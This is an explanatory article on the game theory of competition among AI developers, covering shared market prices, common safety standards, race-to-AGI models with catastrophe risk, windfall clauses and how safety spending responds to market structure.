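# Strategic interaction among AI developers through shared market prices and common safety standards

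## How developers' payoffs depend on one another

An AI developer is a firm that trains advanced AI models, such as OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, or Anthropic, the maker of Claude. Each developer decides how much to sell, how much computing power to buy, how fast to advance its models and how much to spend on keeping them safe. Its earnings depend partly on what the other developers decide. Its prices fall if the others sell much more, and it may lose its entire market if one of them causes a catastrophe.

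Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each party's payoff depends on what the others do. It treats each developer as a player with a set of available choices and a payoff from each outcome, usually profit adjusted for the risk of disaster. A developer's best response is the choice that gives it the highest payoff, given what the others do. In a Nash equilibrium, every player is making a best response, so no player can gain by changing only its own choice. All the players may still dislike that outcome, and a game can have several equilibria, some better for everyone than others.

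### Totals, substitutes and complements

In many models, a developer's payoff depends on its rivals' choices only through an aggregate, which is a total or average of all players' choices, such as the industry's output. In an aggregative game, each player's payoff depends only on its own choice and the aggregate. Player i's payoff is written Π<sub>i</sub>(s<sub>i</sub>, g(s)), where s<sub>i</sub> is the player's own choice and g(s) is the aggregate. Acemoglu and Jensen (2013), in *Aggregate comparative statics*, give competition in output, contests and contributions to public goods as examples. They credit the economist Reinhard Selten with the first systematic study of these games, in 1970. When there are few players, each knows that its own choice shifts g(s), but when there are very many, each can take the aggregate as given, which is the starting point of mean field games.

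Developers' choices are strategic substitutes if each wants to do less when the others do more, and strategic complements if each wants to do more. *Multimarket Oligopoly*, by Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer, introduced the terms. Output is the standard example of substitutes. Suppose each developer's best response is to sell 6 units minus half of what the others sell in total. Two developers settle at 4 units each, since 6 − 4/2 = 4. If a third enters, all three settle at 3. The two incumbents' combined output falls from 8 units to 6, although the industry's total rises to 9.

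Acemoglu and Jensen prove that in any aggregative game with strategic substitutes, entry lowers the aggregate of the existing players. The overall total usually rises, but not always. They also prove that when a change favours a single player, such as a developer finding a cheaper way to run its models, that player does more and the others' aggregate falls. If, in addition, each player loses when the others do more, at least one rival ends up worse off. This result covers only changes that affect one player, so it does not apply when chips become cheaper for everybody at once. Outside this class of games, unless other conditions hold, a firm whose costs fall may produce less, contrary to intuition.

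### Four links between developers

The most familiar link is the product price. When one developer sells more, buyers have more to choose from and the others must charge less. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) uses the Cournot model, in which firms choose quantities and prices then adjust until buyers take everything on offer. A firm's profit falls with its own costs and rises with its rivals' costs, and both effects are stronger when the products are more similar. The paper's competitors are businesses that build on someone else's model, such as travel agencies with a chatbot, but the same calculation applies to firms that sell the models themselves.

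Developers also compete to buy the same chips, electricity and data-centre space, and a large order from one raises the price the rest pay. The aggregate here is total purchases. As with output, a rival's expansion usually gives a developer reason to buy less.

A common safety rule links developers differently. The simplest kind is a minimum standard, a level of safety that every covered developer must meet. A cap on the industry's total risk would link developers more tightly, because any risk one takes would leave less for the others. But even under a minimum standard, a firm's profit depends partly on how the rule affects its rivals' costs, as Tsoy's formula for two firms shows. Each firm's profit is proportional to the square of 2 − γ − 2c + γc′, where c is its own cost per unit, c′ is its rival's, and γ, between 0 and 1, measures how similar the products are. If γ = 0.9, both firms have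 costs of 0.4, and a safety measure adds 0.1 to the cost of any firm that adopts it, a firm that adopts it alone loses about 51% of its profit. If a rule makes both adopt it, each loses about 31%. A developer that intends to be careful anyway therefore has a commercial reason to want the rule to cover its rivals.

That reason does not apply to a voluntary standard. Under the same formula, the firm's profit rises by about 29% if the rival adopts the measure and the firm does not, so price competition alone rewards not adopting it. The firm gains from adopting the measure only if something else is at stake, such as customers who prefer safe products, legal liability, or a disaster that would ruin everyone.

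That disaster is the remaining link between developers' payoffs, and it does not work through prices. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that both lose their profits permanently if a disaster happens. The disaster's hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that it happens given that it has not happened yet, depends on how far the more advanced firm's capability exceeds a safety threshold. The risk therefore depends on the maximum capability, not the total or average, and Acemoglu and Jensen's definition of an aggregate excludes maximums. Their theorems are useful for analyzing output but do not apply to this kind of danger, in which a single developer far ahead of the others can endanger them all.

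### When price effects do damage

A price effect and a physical harm can cost a rival the same amount of money but affect society differently. Suppose a developer expands and the market price falls from 10 to 9. A rival selling 100 units loses 100, and its customers pay 100 less, so the price change has so far only transferred money from the rival to its customers. An externality is an effect of one player's choice on others that the player does not pay for or get paid for. Economists call it a pecuniary externality if it works only through prices. Physical harm is not a transfer of this kind. If a developer's model helps someone shut down a hospital's computers, nobody gains what the patients lose.

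When one firm sells more and the price falls, the revenue its rival loses on existing sales is cancelled out by buyers' savings, but the rival will then respond to the lower price, perhaps by selling less. This response hardly matters in a market with many small sellers, because competition has pushed the price down to the cost of making one more unit, so the last unit the rival gives up was worth about what it cost to make. It matters when a few large sellers have market power, meaning that each can keep the price above that cost by restricting its output. If the price is 10 and one more unit costs 4, each unit a rival withdraws was worth about 10 to some buyer, so about 6 of value is lost. Each firm also ignores the revenue its rivals lose and the savings buyers make when it increases its output. As a result, the firms produce more than would maximise their joint profit, but less than would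 be best for firms and buyers taken together.

Price effects can become wasteful when firms have market power. They can also become wasteful when information is imperfect or when people cannot insure against some risks, as Greenwald and Stiglitz (1984) discuss in *Pecuniary & Market Mediated Externalities*. A small developer that cannot borrow may have to abandon a sound project when chip prices jump, and its loss can exceed the chip seller's gain.

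Frontier AI is a market with few sellers. At the end of November 2026 the leading developers are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, plus Meta if users' votes count. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, with a score of 65 (PYMNTS, *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*), but only at its maximum setting. One step lower, the leaders tie at 62 (thezvi, *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*). *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first on a different set of tasks. On Arena, where users vote between anonymous answers, the best models from Google, Meta and Anthropic scored 1527, 1511 and 1506 in the week to 22 November, and the best Chinese model scored 1488 (IT之家, *AI 大模型周榜*, 2026). By the usual formula for such scores,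 the 39 points between Google's model and the Chinese one mean that voters prefer Google's answer only about 56 times in 100. The gap between leaders and followers is wider on tests. In early November the two leaders scored 60 and 59 on the Artificial Analysis index, while the best model with downloadable weights scored 46 (Souissi, *Google prend la tête, un seul classement ne suffit plus*, 2026). Leads are also short. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped Epoch AI's capability index for about a year from March 2023, and no later model has stayed first for much more than three months.

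### A two-player example

Two developers each choose between being careful and being fast. If both are careful, each earns 6. If one is fast and the other careful, the fast one takes customers from its rival and earns 8, while the careful one earns 2. If both are fast, each earns 4. If a disaster wipes out both payoffs with probability q whenever either developer is fast, the expected payoffs in those cases are multiplied by 1 − q.

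| Choices | No disaster | Disaster with probability q | q = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 6 each | 6 each | 6 each |
| One fast, one careful | 8 and 2 | 8(1 − q) and 2(1 − q) | 4.8 and 1.2 |
| Both fast | 4 each | 4(1 − q) each | 2.4 each |

Without the disaster, a developer does better by being fast whatever its rival does. It earns 8 instead of 6 against a careful rival, and 4 instead of 2 against a fast one. Both developers therefore go fast and earn 4 each, although both would earn 6 if both were careful, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Whether outsiders should regret the outcome depends on why the developers earn less. If they undercut each other's prices, much of what they lose goes to their customers, and an agreement to be "careful" would look a lot like a cartel. If their products do harm, there may be no such gain to others.

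With the disaster, a developer facing a careful rival gets 6 from care and 8(1 − q) from speed, where q is the probability of disaster if either developer is fast. Care is the better reply when q is above 0.25, so mutual care becomes an equilibrium. Against a fast rival, care yields 2(1 − q) and speed yields 4(1 − q). Speed yields more at every q below 1, so mutual speed remains an equilibrium. Because the fast rival already creates the danger, a developer that slows down alone loses sales without making anyone safer.

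The game has become a coordination problem. Each developer wants to do what the other does, and both prefer the careful equilibrium. Care is now a strategic complement. Without the disaster, choosing care lowers a developer's payoff by 2 whatever its rival does. With the disaster, choosing care raises its payoff by 8q − 2 if the rival is careful, but by only 2q − 2 if the rival is fast.

A developer does better by being careful if it thinks the probability that its rival will be careful is above (1 − q)/(3q). This cutoff is about 78% at q = 0.3, 50% at q = 0.4, and 33% at q = 0.5. Two developers who both know the risk is well above the threshold can still end up racing, because neither is confident enough that the other will be careful.

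In the prisoner's dilemma, a promise to be careful achieves little, because each developer gains by breaking it even if the other keeps its promise. The payoffs have to change, and in this example a fine of more than 2 for being fast would work. At q = 0.4, believable assurances are enough, though a fine of more than 1.2 would make care the better choice whatever the other developer does. These thresholds are based only on what the developers stand to lose. People outside the industry, who bear most of the damage in a real catastrophe, would want both developers to be careful at a much lower q.

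Mutual speed persists in the table partly because each developer chooses once and cannot react to the other. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can change speed at any moment. They can race, which means developing at full speed, or pace, which means holding capability to the speed at which safety advances. When the hazard is low, racing is an equilibrium and two level firms cannot sustain pacing. At intermediate hazards both are equilibria, much as in the table when q is above 0.25. At high hazards pacing is still an equilibrium but racing is not, which never happens in the table. Racing stops being an equilibrium because a rival can respond when a firm pauses. The pause leaves the rival alone in front, and since only the more advanced firm's capability determines the hazard, the rival now controls how much danger both firms face. If the danger is great enough, it is in the rival's own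 interest to stop too. Faster progress on safety also favours pacing, but if the hazard is low enough, racing remains an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

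## Races for a single prize

The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model keep earning profits until a disaster stops them. Other models assume one large prize for the first team to build a very powerful AI. Each team decides only once how careful to be, so these models leave out how a race unfolds over time. But they give exact formulas for how much safety a team will give up to win.

### Safety as a handicap

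*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out a model that several later papers extend or criticise. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The other teams never finish, so their precautions do not affect the probability of disaster.

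A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster leaves every team with 0. If a rival's AI works, a team gets 1 − e, where e, called enmity, measures how much the team minds a rival's win. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader's capability exceeds the follower's by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by choosing a safety level below s − D. Winning that way is worth slightly less than s − D to the follower. Losing is worth (1 − e)s, because the leader's AI works with probability s and the follower then gets 1 − e. The follower therefore undercuts the leader if

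s − D > (1 − e)s, which is the same as s > D/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can be without losing, so it chooses a safety level of D/e, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead (D) of 0.3 and enmity (e) of 1, its safety is 0.3 and the risk of disaster is 70%. With the same lead and enmity of 0.5, its safety is 0.6 and the risk is 40%. If enmity is 0.3 or less, the leader can choose complete safety.

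Armstrong and colleagues arrive at the same formula. When e is below 1, other equilibria also exist, in which the leader's safety lies between D and D/e. Each requires the follower to cut its own safety so far that it would regret winning, so D/e is the more sensible prediction.

The follower never wins in this model, but it determines how dangerous the winner is. The danger is greatest when the teams are tied (D = 0), because any precaution would then put the leader behind, however capable both teams are.

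### The number of teams and what they know

The number of teams does not appear in D/e, but extra teams add to the danger by making the race closer. Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random, with all values between 0 and μ equally likely. The average gap between the best and second-best of n teams is then μ/(n + 1), which is a third of μ with two teams and a sixth with five. A larger μ makes capability matter more in the race and skimping on safety matter less. If μ is below e, the average risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)). With μ = 0.5 and e = 1, the risk is 83% with two teams and 92% with five.

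They also solve two cases in which teams know less. A team that knows nobody's capability, not even its own, chooses a safety level of μ/(en). A team that knows only its own capability, x, chooses x/(en − e + 1). In both cases the safety level is capped at 1. With μ = 2 and e = 1, the risks of disaster are as follows.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
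| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Complete ignorance is never more dangerous than the alternatives in this model, but extra teams still raise the risk under it. With n teams, each suffers from its own carelessness only if it wins, which happens with probability 1/n, but the chance that a small cut in safety will win the race does not shrink in the same way.

When teams know only their own capabilities, the weak ones take the risks, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. Adding teams can therefore lower the risk, though it usually raises it. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk is 3% with two teams and about 1.3% with five, because at least one of the five is probably strong enough to win safely.

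When everyone's capability is public, even a strong leader takes risks if a rival is close behind. With full enmity, public knowledge is therefore at least as dangerous as private knowledge. When enmity and μ are both low, private knowledge can be more dangerous. With two teams and both enmity and μ at 0.5, the risk is 78% if capabilities are private and 67% if they are public.

How far these results apply to real races depends on the model's assumption that a team with even a slightly higher score wins for certain. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) lets the weaker side win sometimes. It models two states racing for a dangerous military technology, and a parameter m, the decisiveness of the race, determines how much a lead in score raises a state's chance of winning. By the paper's formula, a state with a lead of 0.3 wins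 57% of the time at m = 1 and 95% at m = 10. As m grows without limit, the better score always wins, as in the older model.

Public knowledge then leads states that find they are far apart to compete less, but states that find they are close cut safety sharply. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that public knowledge is less risky than private knowledge unless the race is highly decisive. More decisive races are also usually more dangerous in themselves. The danger rises further if the loser's technology can also cause a disaster, because each side relies partly on the other's precautions.

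They expect decisiveness to be high when a technology is a new version of an existing one, and low when researchers must search widely for an idea that works. Much of today's AI progress looks like new versions of existing technology. Developers' test scores are largely public and their leads are short, and in these models publishing capabilities would do the most harm under those conditions. But a leaderboard lead is only a rough guide to who would be first to a decisive breakthrough, and the models cover only that breakthrough.

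### When the least careful player sets the risk

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models a different source of danger. Every player ends up with a usable technology, and a catastrophe happens if any of them has gone past a safe limit that nobody knows in advance. The risk therefore depends on the loosest restrictions anyone has chosen. Looser restrictions also make a technology more powerful. A player whose technology has strength x wins with probability x<sup>α</sup> divided by the sum of x<sup>α</sup> over all players, so a higher α makes a small advantage more decisive.

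Polborn proves that in any pure-strategy equilibrium, meaning one in which nobody chooses at random, all players choose the same restrictions. Suppose one player's technology has strength 5 and the other's has strength 8. The more careful player could also go to 8 without adding to the danger, because its rival has already created that risk. If α = 1, its chance of winning would rise from 38% to 50%. It would benefit however much it fears a catastrophe, so loosening restrictions is a strategic complement for any player more careful than the least careful one.

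The player who values winning most has the strongest reason to break away from a common safety level, so that player determines which levels can last. Dropping all restrictions is always an equilibrium, for the same reason that both developers choosing speed is an equilibrium in the two-developer example. Safer equilibria may also exist, and if players move one after another, only the best equilibrium remains.

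In this model, a single developer would be safer than two rivals because it has no contest to win. Two rivals are usually the worst case, and adding more players makes everyone more careful. A common level of restrictions can be an equilibrium only if the temptation to break away from it, απ(N − 1)/(N(N + π)), is no greater than the percentage fall in the chance of survival when restrictions are loosened by 1%. Here N is the number of players, and π is what winning is worth to the player who values it most, compared with a loss of 1 from a catastrophe. With α = 1 and π = 0.1, the temptation is 0.024 for two players and 0.016 for five.

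The result depends on the size of the prize. If π = 10, the temptation is 0.42 with two players and 0.53 with five, so the larger group is more reckless. If π = 1, two players and three are equally tempted. Polborn's result therefore fits a catastrophe whose harm exceeds the benefit of winning, such as extinction. π might be above 1 for a smaller disaster, from which the winner could recover and still enjoy its prize.

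Polborn's results differ from those of Armstrong and colleagues because their models differ on when a reckless player suffers from its own recklessness. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, it suffers only if it wins, which is less likely in a crowded race. In Polborn's model, a player that loosens restrictions beyond the common level raises the risk for everyone, including itself, whether or not it wins. As players are added, loosening restrictions becomes less likely to change the winner, while the loss from a catastrophe stays the same.

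### Dividing resources between speed and safety

A year later, Polborn and two co-authors reached a more familiar answer in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026). The paper studies firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of "doom" but delays AGI's arrival.

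They find that fragmentation, or dividing the same total resources among more firms, shifts spending from safety to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and with a higher risk. When the number of firms passes a critical level, the expected value to them of reaching AGI turns from positive to negative, yet they still race. Giving every firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but the effect on the risk of doom once it arrives reverses at the same critical number.

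A small invented example produces all of these results. Each firm spends a share a of its resources on speed, and its chance of reaching AGI at any moment is proportional to that spending. If it gets there first, the probability of doom is a. Without doom, the winner gains 1 and the losers gain nothing, while every firm loses 1 if doom occurs. Firms prefer gains to come early and losses to come late. The industry's total resources are fixed in the middle columns of the table, and every firm has ten times the resources in the last column.

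| Firms | Risk of doom | Expected value of AGI to each firm | Risk with ten times the resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | +0.71 | 6% |
| 2 | 22% | +0.17 | 20% |
| 3 | 25% | 0 | 25% |
| 5 | 27% | −0.13 | 28% |

With more firms, each has a smaller chance of the prize but bears the whole loss if there is a catastrophe. At five firms, each firm's expected gain is about 0.15 (a 73% chance of a good outcome, divided by five), while its expected loss from a 27% chance of doom is 0.27. Leaving the race would not help, because a firm that quits gives up its chance of winning and is still exposed to the risk from the other four. Dziuda gives the same explanation in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. The critical number of firms in the example is 2 + V/L, where V is the prize and L is each firm's loss from doom, so a bigger prize allows more firms to race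 before AGI becomes a bad bet.

The effect of extra resources reverses because winning ends the race. A firm deciding whether to rush compares winning early with staying in the race a little longer. Extra resources bring AGI closer for every firm. If AGI is a good bet, this makes staying in the race more valuable, so each firm has less reason to sacrifice safety for an early win. If AGI is a bad bet, this brings a likely loss closer, so an early win becomes more attractive. At the critical number, AGI is worth nothing on average, so its timing does not affect the choice.

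A cap on resources could therefore make AGI more dangerous when it arrives if there are only a few firms, and a subsidy for computing power could make it less dangerous. But the subsidy would also make AGI arrive sooner, leaving governments and everyone else less time to prepare. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that policies such as consolidation and limits on resources can improve welfare only in some environments.

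*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also finds that firms may race even when racing has a negative expected value, in what it calls the "suicide region". A higher risk of catastrophe makes this region larger, because only being first offers any chance of survival, though a slim one. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, a high enough hazard rules out racing.

### Changing the prize

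If firms race because of the prize, changing the prize might do more than asking them to be careful. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculates how much of the danger comes from the contest. In the calculation, three labs advance from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. When the labs race, they take 18 months and run a 75% risk of catastrophe. Under a common rule that sets the research share best for the labs together, they take 69 months and the risk is about 4%.

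Each lab goes too fast because it wants the prize and ignores the risk that its speed imposes on the others. Removing the contest first closes more than 90% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule if racing carries a 75% risk, and 69% if it carries a 25% risk. Removing the contest matters less if labs have already been made to count the full risk. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap in the 75% case and 44% in the 25% case.

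These figures depend on assumptions. The duration, the risk and the number of labs are judgments taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also sets the strength of the contest so that labs choose the racing speed he has assumed, and he therefore attributes to the prize any speed that the other forces in the model cannot explain.

One way to shrink the prize is a windfall clause, which O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020. Firms promise that if AI ever earns them extremely large profits, they will give much of the money to good causes. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds such a promise to the model of Armstrong and colleagues. The winner gives away a share τ of the prize. Firms may not value the good causes as highly as their own profits, so a second number, w, measures how bad a donation is for them compared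 with a disaster, just as e does for a rival's win. The clause multiplies enmity by (1 − τ)/(1 − τw).

In the earlier case with D = 0.3 and e = 1, the risk was 70%. If firms pledge half the prize and w = 0.4, enmity falls to 0.625, the leader's safety rises to 0.48, and the risk falls to 52%. The leader's expected payoff rises from 0.30 to 0.38, even though it gives half the prize away, because it is more likely to have a prize. The follower's expected payoff rises from 0 to 0.14. A pledge of about 80% would make the leader completely safe. But if firms think a donation is as bad as a disaster (w = 1), pledging has no effect on safety.

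Bova and colleagues find that firms sign the clause more readily when the race is more dangerous, because they gain more from sharing the risk. The clause could take effect only if every competitor signs, so that no firm can enjoy the safer race without signing. Making the winner pay is harder, because a firm that has just built the most powerful technology in the world may be able to obstruct any court that tries to enforce the promise.

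In Gan's model, open source would remove the prize if every lab published its capability findings at once, because no lab could get ahead. Each lab's research would also advance all the others, so each would bear the full risk it adds and would slow to the pace of the common rule. Gan points out that in practice, releases come late, labs keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what the labs publish.

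Armstrong and colleagues' model leads to nearly the opposite conclusion. If sharing makes teams equally capable, D is zero and the winner takes no precautions. The models differ in what a lab can still do after sharing its work: in Armstrong's, a team can still win by skimping on safety, while in Gan's, anything a lab gains by going faster passes at once to its rivals. Sharing therefore helps only if it is fast and complete enough to stop anyone from getting ahead. If labs publish only their test scores, rivals learn how close they are, but there is still a prize to race for.

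### Are fewer firms safer?

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that more firms make the race riskier, and Gan finds that each lab races harder when there are more labs. Gan's result assumes that the industry's hazard at a given research share does not depend on the number of labs. If every new lab adds its own full hazard, each may slow down as others join, but the total risk still rises in the cases he calculates. The main exception is Polborn's 2025 paper, where cutting the number of players from five to two makes those remaining more reckless if the harm of losing everything exceeds the benefit of winning. In that case, only going from two players to one is sure to help.

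The effect of a merger also depends on which teams merge, and a merger between laggards can make a race more dangerous even though it reduces the number of teams. Suppose three teams have capabilities of 1.0, 0.7 and 0.6, and every team knows all three values. With e = 1, the leader's margin of 0.3 gives a 70% risk in Armstrong and colleagues' model. If the top two merge and keep a capability of 1.0, the margin grows to 0.4 and the risk falls to 60%. If the two followers merge and reach 0.9 by pooling their work, the margin shrinks to 0.1 and the risk rises to 90%.

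An extra competitor can also reduce the risk if it is careful enough. UChicago News describes a model in which a public project that puts safety ahead of speed would encourage private firms to be more cautious. The model also predicts that rivals will slow down when one firm convincingly commits to caution. In Gan's model, however, rivals' responses depend on how the prize is divided and may not reinforce one firm's restraint.

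Fewer firms also means more market power. In the earlier market, where each developer's best response is to sell 6 units minus half of what the others sell, five developers sell 10 units in total and charge 2 above cost. Their customers gain 50 and the firms earn 20. A single developer sells 6 units and charges 6 above cost, so customers gain only 18 and the firm earns 36. The market's total value falls from 70 to 54, and customers lose nearly two thirds of their gains.

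Whether the extra safety is worth the loss from market power depends on what a catastrophe would destroy. In the table above, the risk is 27% with five firms and 14% with one. If a catastrophe would wipe out only the value of this market, five firms are better, with an expected value of about 51 against 46 for one. The single firm is better if the rest of society would also lose more than about 36. That is only about half the market's value, and the disasters in these models could do far more harm. If merging the firms reliably halved the risk, the loss from market power would therefore not be enough on its own to rule out a merger.

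It is doubtful whether a merger would make the race safer. These models can't be checked against past AGI races, because there have been none, and they treat each race as a single event, whereas firms in repeated races may copy whatever worked for others. A merger may also leave out the most important rival. *Should there be just one western AGI project* argues that a single project would reduce racing among Western developers but that its effect on the race with China is unclear. If one Western project faced one Chinese project, the race would have two players, which is the most reckless case in Polborn's model when the harm from a catastrophe would exceed the value of winning.

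## Competition through product prices

In most race models, a team earns nothing unless it finishes first, but real developers sell products along the way. The prices they can charge depend on how much all of them sell, and this affects how much each one gains by making its product safer.

### Output, price and the cost of accidents

In Tsoy's version of the Cournot model, where firms choose how much to sell, firm i's price is

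p<sub>i</sub> = 1 − q<sub>i</sub> − γ × (total output of the other firms),

where q<sub>i</sub> is the firm's own output per customer and γ is again the similarity of the products. If c is the firm's cost per unit, its best response is to sell half of 1 − c − γ × (the others' output). When all m firms have the same cost, each sells

q = (1 − c)/(2 + γ(m − 1)).

The price is then q above cost, so a firm earns q² per customer. With c = 0.4 and γ = 0.8, two firms each sell 0.214 at a price of 0.614. Five firms each sell 0.115, and the price falls to 0.515.

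Part of a firm's unit cost comes from accidents. If a travel agency's chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice, the agency may pay a fine or damage its reputation. In the earlier example with Tsoy's formula, a safety measure raised unit cost, so a firm that adopted it alone was at a disadvantage in price competition. A measure that lowers unit cost by preventing expensive accidents gives that firm an advantage.

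Suppose there are two firms and γ = 0.8. If one firm cuts its unit cost, its output rises by 0.595 per unit of cost reduction when its rival's cost stays the same, but by only 0.357 when the rival makes the same cut. The difference of 0.238 is business taken from the rival, whose output falls by that amount if it does not cut its cost.

This extra business can make a safety programme attractive to each firm even when the programme lowers the firms' joint profit. For example, with 1,000 customers, a programme might cost 10 and cut a firm's unit cost from 0.40 to 0.35.

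| Who runs the programme | Profit of a firm that runs it, after paying 10 | Profit of a firm that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Neither firm | – | 45.9 |
| One firm | 49.6 | 41.0 |
| Both firms | 43.9 | – |

Each firm earns more by running the programme, whatever its rival does, but both would earn more if neither ran it. This is another prisoner's dilemma, but here it pushes the firms towards safety. The two firms together lose about 4, while their customers gain about 14 from lower prices and larger sales. An agreement to skip the programme would therefore benefit the firms at their customers' expense. The programme is worth slightly less to a firm whose rival also runs it, so this kind of safety is a weak strategic substitute.

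### Who pays for safety in a supply chain

Tsoy's full model has one provider, which trains an AI model, and several downstream firms that build products on it. The provider first decides how much safety training to give the model. It then bargains with each firm separately over the fee for access. The firms add safety training of their own and finally choose how much to sell. Everyone anticipates the later stages, so it is easiest to solve the model backwards, starting with the sales.

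When a firm decides on its own safety training, its accident cost per unit is b/(k + n<sup>ρ</sup>)<sup>β</sup>. Here n is the provider's safety data, k is the data the firm adds, and b measures how expensive accidents are. The exponent ρ is below 1 because the provider's data fit a firm's particular task less well than its own data do. A higher β means that accidents fall faster as data increase. If each piece of data costs the firm λ, it wants a total safety level, k + n<sup>ρ</sup>, of

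(βbA/λ)<sup>1/(1 + β)</sup>,

where A is the rate at which the firm's profit rises as its unit cost falls. The firm adds only what the provider has not already supplied.

The same formula gives the safety level that maximises the industry's joint profit if A measures the effect on joint profit instead. For two firms with γ = 0.8, the firm's own A is about 1.67 times as large, because joint profit leaves out business taken from a rival. With β = 1, the firms choose a safety level 29% above the one that maximises joint profit. This is 6% below the level that is best for firms and customers together, because firms ignore part of what customers gain. A third firm would raise safety slightly above that level, because more of the spending would go on moving customers between similar products.

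More competitors can make products less safe. Safety data cost a firm the same however many units it sells, so a firm with a small market share gains less from them. If the market stays the same size, going from two firms to five lowers each firm's safety level by about 20%. For a given number of firms, competition makes them spend more on safety than a cartel would, but adding firms reduces what each one spends.

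The provider has a weaker incentive to invest in safety because its work helps every downstream firm, but it must bargain for a share of the benefit. In Tsoy's model, each firm pays a fee that covers the cost of running the model plus a share of what the firm gains from using it. Suppose safety work costing 1 would save each of ten firms 0.15. The work is worth 1.5 in total, but a provider that gets half of each firm's gain receives only 0.75, so it does not do the work. The firms would be better off if they jointly paid the provider to do it, but each firm bargains separately.

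Under subscription fees, the provider invests only a quarter of what would maximise industry profit if it gets half the gains, if ρ = 0.5, and if the firms still do some safety work themselves. If it charges by the token, the small unit of text that models read and write, its investment falls to about 18% in the two-firm example. A charge per token raises the firm's unit cost and reduces its sales, so each dollar the provider collects costs the firm about $1.19.

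The provider can also overinvest in safety, exceeding the level that maximises industry profit, if it does so much that the firms do nothing themselves. In the two-firm example with subscription fees, this happens if the provider gets more than 60% of the gains. Each firm will pay for safety that keeps it level with its rival, even though the firms jointly gain less.

Tsoy also considers competition among several providers. If customers could switch freely, providers would undercut one another until none profited from serving them. If switching is costly, competition lowers fees but leaves safety investment unchanged. A firm that uses an open-weight model, one that anybody can download, generally ends up with less safety because no provider adds to the firm's own safety work.

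Making the provider pay part of the firms' existing accident costs changes only the fees, because the provider passes the expense on. New penalties encourage safety if training can prevent most of the accidents. Otherwise, they mainly shrink the market, which reduces the return on safety. A binding minimum standard for downstream products raises safety in this model, but a very strict one may drive the provider out of the market. In an earlier model, weak regulation could backfire.

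Tsoy's model covers only lower-impact errors that are costly to the firm and become steadily rarer as safety data increase. It excludes catastrophes and assumes that AI never helps one firm drive the others out of the market. Competition may therefore make a travel agency careful about its chatbot's advice without making a developer careful about a disaster that would ruin the whole industry.

### Competing on price and quality

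In Bertrand competition, firms set prices instead of quantities, and each buyer takes the best offer. If products are identical and capacity is unlimited, two firms are enough to push the price down to cost, because either could win the whole market by charging slightly less. Under those conditions, a developer will sell nothing if it spends a little more than its rival on precautions that buyers do not value.

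Developers also compete on the quality of their models' answers. *Test-Time Compute Games* (Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) studies companies that choose how much computing a model does before it answers. More computing usually improves the answer, but the customer pays for all of it. In the paper's example, one provider can answer with 70% accuracy at a cost of $0.25 or with 90% accuracy at a cost of $1. It charges 25% more than its cost, and the user values each percentage point of accuracy at $0.02.

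After paying, the user is better off by $1.09 with the cheap answer and $0.55 with the expensive one. The best offer from a rival is worth $0.38 to the user, so the provider can sell the expensive answer without losing the user. It does so because it makes a profit of $0.25 instead of $0.06. Together, the user and provider are $0.35 worse off than with the cheap answer.

Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that when users always choose the best offer, the strongest provider serves everyone. It sells as much computing as it can while still beating the best offer its rivals could make. The researchers also simulated markets for answering school mathematics questions, with assumed profit margins and values for accuracy. The waste was 16% of the total value with nine ordinary models and 0.6% with three models trained to reason step by step.

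The proposed remedy is an auction in which providers bid a price and a quality, and the runner-up's bid determines what the winner receives. This recovers all the lost value, but users do not always benefit. In the example, the user would gain $0.50 instead of $0.55, and the provider would take the rest. Something similar would probably happen with safety that buyers can see. A leading developer only has to offer a better combination of price, quality and safety than the runner-up, so its safety can stay well below what its customers would be willing to pay for.

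Real developers cannot serve unlimited demand. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, combine limited capacity with logit demand, in which customers' tastes differ and a better offer wins more customers but not all of them. Their price has three parts:

price = basic running cost + κ/(1 − u) + 1/(1 − s),

where u is the share of capacity in use, s is the developer's market share and κ measures the cost of congestion. The congestion charge is 2κ when half the capacity is in use and 10κ at 90%. The last term is the markup from market power, which is 2 for two equal firms and 1.25 for five, in the model's units. It never falls below 1, so the price stays above cost however many firms there are.

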